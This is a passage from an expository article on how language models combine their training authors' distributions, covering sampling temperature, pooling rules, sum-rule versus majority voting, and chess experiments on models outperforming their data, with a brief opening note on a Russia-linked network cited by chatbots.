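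Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references to gaps in the available information rather than to successful manipulation. Context weights would produce a similar pattern in training, because a few articles can receive most of the weight on a claim that nobody else discusses.

Neither test shows that the network changed what models learned in training, because chatbots can also search the web while answering. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found chatbots citing the network's sites, and Wikipedia articles linking to them. Retrieval alone can change a model's answers. In an experiment on territorial disputes, Li and colleagues supplied models with articles from a country's state media, and the models' answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which mostly target foreign readers.

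Developers can respond by setting a publisher's weight to zero. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. They also filtered Russian-language text by topic, because most of it comes from Russia, where the law restricts what people can publish. A topic filter may also remove text by independent Russian writers, which would reduce their weight on those subjects.

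## How sampling temperature changes the rule

Sampling at temperature 1 follows the linear pool exactly, but users often choose a lower temperature to get more predictable text. The program then divides every logit by the temperature $T$ before applying the softmax, which raises the probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescales them. If the model outputs the linear pool $\bar P$, the program samples from

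$$Q_T(y)=\frac{\bar P(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_z\bar P(z)^{1/T}}$$

Below 1, this *sharpens* the distribution, making likely tokens likelier. If columnist A has three quarters of the weight after "The ruling was" and B has the rest, the results are:

| Temperature | fair | unfair | expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 1 (linear pool) | 0.605 | 0.215 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
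| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| near 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

B wrote a quarter of these sentences, but at $T=0.5$ B's favourite word appears only a tenth of the time. Lowering the temperature reduces the influence of authors who are in the minority in the current context. A local historian who has nearly all the weight in contexts about one village loses nothing to other authors there, however little the historian wrote overall.

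### The order of sharpening and pooling

Sharpening each author's distribution before averaging gives a different result. At $T=0.5$, A's distribution becomes (0.951, 0.001, 0.048) and B's becomes (0.001, 0.951, 0.048). Their average with the same weights is (0.714, 0.238, 0.048), so "unfair" keeps more than twice the probability it has when we sharpen the pool. Sharpening each author's distribution makes that author more consistent but doesn't change the authors' weights. Near temperature 0, the average is (0.75, 0.25, 0), a random dictatorship in which the chosen author always writes their favourite word.

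With logarithmic pooling, the order makes no difference, because

$$\Big(\prod_iP_i(y)^{w_i}\Big)^{1/T}=\prod_i\Big(P_i(y)^{1/T}\Big)^{w_i}$$

and rescaling doesn't affect the ratios between tokens. For A and B, both orders give (0.743, 0.019, 0.238). With $n$ authors and equal weights, setting $T=1/n$ turns the logarithmic pool into the plain product of the authors' distributions, which is a multiplicative pool.

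Researchers who average the predictions of several neural networks face the same choice of order. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) recommends averaging first, and *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) writes this method as the formula above, with networks in place of authors. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) found little difference between the two orders in tests on image classifiers. Networks trained on the same images probably disagree much less than A and B do, and the order would make no difference if they agreed completely.

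Forecasters also sharpen averages, to correct under-confidence. *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that a linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts can be under-confident because disagreement between the forecasters spreads it out. The usual remedy is *extremizing*, which moves the average closer to 0 or 1. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) cites evidence that extremizing improved forecasts of international events, but criticises it as an ad hoc correction.

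For the ten authors who each reached 0.6 on independent evidence, sharpening their average at a temperature of 0.1 gives 0.98, the same as multiplying their opinions. But sharpening would also give 0.98 if they had all read the same article, and that would be wrong. The linear pool is already calibrated as a prediction of what authors write next, so sharpening can only make that prediction worse.

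### Sharpening tokens and sharpening texts

Programs apply temperature one token at a time. This differs from raising the probability of each whole text to the power $1/T$ and rescaling once, although Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that the two are the same. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof. Under token-by-token sampling, a text $z$ with tokens $z_1,z_2,\dots$ has probability

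$$\frac{P(z)^{1/T}}{\prod_tZ_t},\qquad Z_t=\sum_vP(v\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})^{1/T}$$

The product in the denominator generally varies from text to text, whereas sharpening whole texts divides them all by the same number.

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example with two-letter answers. The first letter is "a" with probability 0.6, and if so, the second is also "a" with probability 0.9. If the first letter is "b", the second is equally likely to be either letter. At $T=0.5$, token-by-token sampling starts with "b" 30.8% of the time, but sharpening whole answers lowers this to 21.3%, because no single answer that starts with "b" is very likely. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that, in general, sharpening whole texts favours tokens with more predictable continuations.

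Lowering the temperature token by token can favor different authors than lowering it over whole texts. Suppose 40% of the articles on a subject are identical copies of one press release. Columnists wrote the other 60%, which all start with the same word, different from the press release's first word, and then continue in 100 equally likely ways. At $T=0.5$, token-by-token sampling produces a columnist's article 69% of the time. Applying the same temperature to the probabilities of whole texts produces the press release 98% of the time, because the press release has probability 0.4 and each columnist's version has 0.006.

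This preference for predictable continuations may help when there is a right answer. Karan and Du approximated whole-text sharpening by repeatedly rewriting a draft from a random point onwards and using the two versions' probabilities to decide which to keep. Without further training of the model, this procedure nearly matched a standard reinforcement learning method on mathematics problems and beat it on programming problems.

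### Whether temperature zero is a majority vote

At temperatures near 0, a model almost always picks the word with the highest pooled probability, which can be a word that no author favours. Zhang and colleagues' description of low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the people who produced the training data is therefore not quite right. Suppose author E writes "fair", "unfair" and "expected" with probabilities (0.55, 0, 0.45), and author F with (0, 0.55, 0.45). Their equal-weight pool is (0.275, 0.275, 0.45), so the model writes "expected". If E and F each voted for their favourite word, "fair" and "unfair" would get one vote each and "expected" none.

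Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998) distinguish the *sum rule* from voting in *On Combining Classifiers*. The sum rule picks the option with the highest average probability. A vote first changes each expert's probabilities to 1 for their favourite and 0 for everything else, and then counts. Sampling near temperature 0 follows the sum rule. The two rules are certain to agree only if each author always writes one particular word in that context, which may differ between authors. Even then, the result is a plurality vote, since a word can win with less than half of the weight.

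The sum rule can also overrule a majority. If two authors write "fair" 51% of the time and "unfair" 49%, and a third always writes "unfair", the pool gives "unfair" a probability of 66%. The rule resembles cumulative voting, in which each voter divides a fixed number of points among the options.

Zhang and colleagues' formal argument for the majority-vote description shows only that a softmax puts all its probability on the highest value as the temperature approaches 0. The argument does not use the experts' first choices. In their illustration, two experts each favour a different bad move, and a good move that is neither expert's first choice has the highest average probability.

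Developers sometimes hold a real vote by sampling many answers from a model and returning the most common one. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) separately measures the gains from lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 and from voting among 16 samples. With enough samples at temperature 1, such a vote also follows the sum rule, but for final answers instead of tokens. If the columnists' 100 versions all reached the same conclusion, the vote would count them together, and they would beat the press release.

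### Axioms lost below temperature 1

Lowering the temperature gives up several properties of the linear pool. In the next table, A and B have equal weight.

| Property | Example | At temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Six authors always write "fair", three "unfair" and one "expected" | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) |
| Keeping a shared distribution | C and D both write (0.41, 0.41, 0.18) | (0.41, 0.41, 0.18) | (0.46, 0.46, 0.09) |
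| Independence of clones among options | B replaces half of their uses of "unfair" with "unjust" | "fair" stays at 0.41 | "fair" rises from 0.46 to 0.59 |
| Independence from the tokenizer | "Unexpected" replaces "expected", and the tokenizer splits it and "unfair" after "un" | "fair" stays at 0.41 | "fair" falls from 0.46 to 0.33 |

The third row is an example of vote splitting. Near temperature 0, B's use of a synonym would turn a tie between "fair" and "unfair" into a certain win for "fair". Eventwise independence fails too, since a sharpened pool preserves zeros but is not a linear pool. Neutrality, monotonicity and reinforcement still hold.

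Lowering the temperature towards 0 also removes strategyproofness. Suppose 40% of authors always write "fair", 35% "unfair" and 25% "expected", and the last group prefers "unfair" to "fair". At temperature 1, switching to "unfair" would only take probability from their favourite word. Near temperature 0, "fair" wins if they write honestly and "unfair" wins if they switch, so they have a reason to misrepresent their preferences. However, sampling near temperature 0 meets Gibbard's version of unanimity, because a word that is every author's most common choice always appears.

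### When a model can beat its best author

Zhang and colleagues gave the first demonstration that a lower temperature can make a model outperform everyone whose data it learned from. They also proved that sampling at temperature 1 cannot achieve this in their setting, where $k$ experts all face the same situations equally often. Let $R(P)$ be the expected reward of acting according to $P$. It is a sum of probabilities times rewards, so the average distribution earns the average of the experts' rewards:

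$$R(\bar P)=\frac1k\sum_iR(P_i)\le\max_iR(P_i)$$

They then show that always taking the likeliest action beats the best expert if and only if sampling at every temperature below some threshold also does.

The example of E and F shows how much this depends on the errors. If "expected" is the right answer, E, F and their pool are each right 45% of the time, and near temperature 0 the model is always right. If "fair" is right, E is right 55% of the time and the pool 27.5%, but near temperature 0 the model is always wrong.

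Lowering the temperature works best when mistakes are scattered. Suppose ten experts each know the answers to a different tenth of a set of four-choice questions and guess the rest at random. Each expert is right 32.5% of the time. On every question, the pool assigns probability 0.325 to the right answer and 0.225 to each wrong one, so its most likely answer is always right.

The paper's formula for temperature is flawed. It applies the softmax to probabilities, making each new probability proportional to $e^{\bar P(y)/T}$, whereas language models apply it to logits, which are log-probabilities up to a constant. At temperature 1, the paper's formula would turn (0.605, 0.215, 0.18) into (0.43, 0.29, 0.28) instead of leaving it unchanged. The theorems still hold because they depend only on the limit as temperature approaches 0, which is the same for both formulas.

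### The chess experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on human chess games from the website Lichess. Each model learned only from games by players rated up to a fixed limit. It received the moves as text, without the board or the rules. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its data. Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's result to a lack of diversity, and they found that moves in common positions varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits. Three models are weak evidence for this, though. Another possible explanation is that a network of this size, playing without the board, cannot get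 much beyond 1500.

For the model with the 1000 limit, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, with much larger gains in a few positions. This fits the idea that averaging removes occasional blunders. But a lower temperature also removes mistakes that the network adds, such as illegal moves, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of pooling players.

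Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues had seen part of this earlier. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, they reported that each version of their program played above the level of the players it imitated. They compared the 1100 version to a committee of 1100-rated players who average out their individual mistakes. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives that version's Lichess rating in fast games as 1487. However, CSSLab (2020) found that Maia predicted the exact move in more than a quarter of terrible blunders. Lowering the temperature would not remove a blunder that most players at that level make.

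### What later work changed

The proof about temperature 1 requires the experts' weights to be the same in every context. Abreu and colleagues dropped this condition in 2025. If the weights can vary by context, the average can beat every expert without any sharpening. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cooking questions correctly, and a cook does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each is right 60% of the time. If each has 90% of the weight in their own subject, the pool is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84% of the time.

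Cunningham (2023) had already identified both routes, averaging out noise and drawing on specialists, in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*. Drawing on specialists helps only if the people who write most about a subject know most about it. Cunningham points out that a model that imitates the people who usually write about astrology will answer questions about it as an astrologer would.

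Abreu and colleagues also tested the first route on invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right and made independent errors. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its accuracy was close to that of the experts.

Sharpening makes shared errors more frequent, and training a model towards its own majority answer can make them permanent. *SIMIT* (2026) analyses methods that adapt a model to a single question by rewarding agreement with its most common answer. If a wrong answer starts with a probability of at least 0.75 and each round uses 32 samples, it has at least a 98% chance of remaining the most common answer through ten rounds. The result does not extend to training on many questions together, where learning from one question can correct the model's answer to another.
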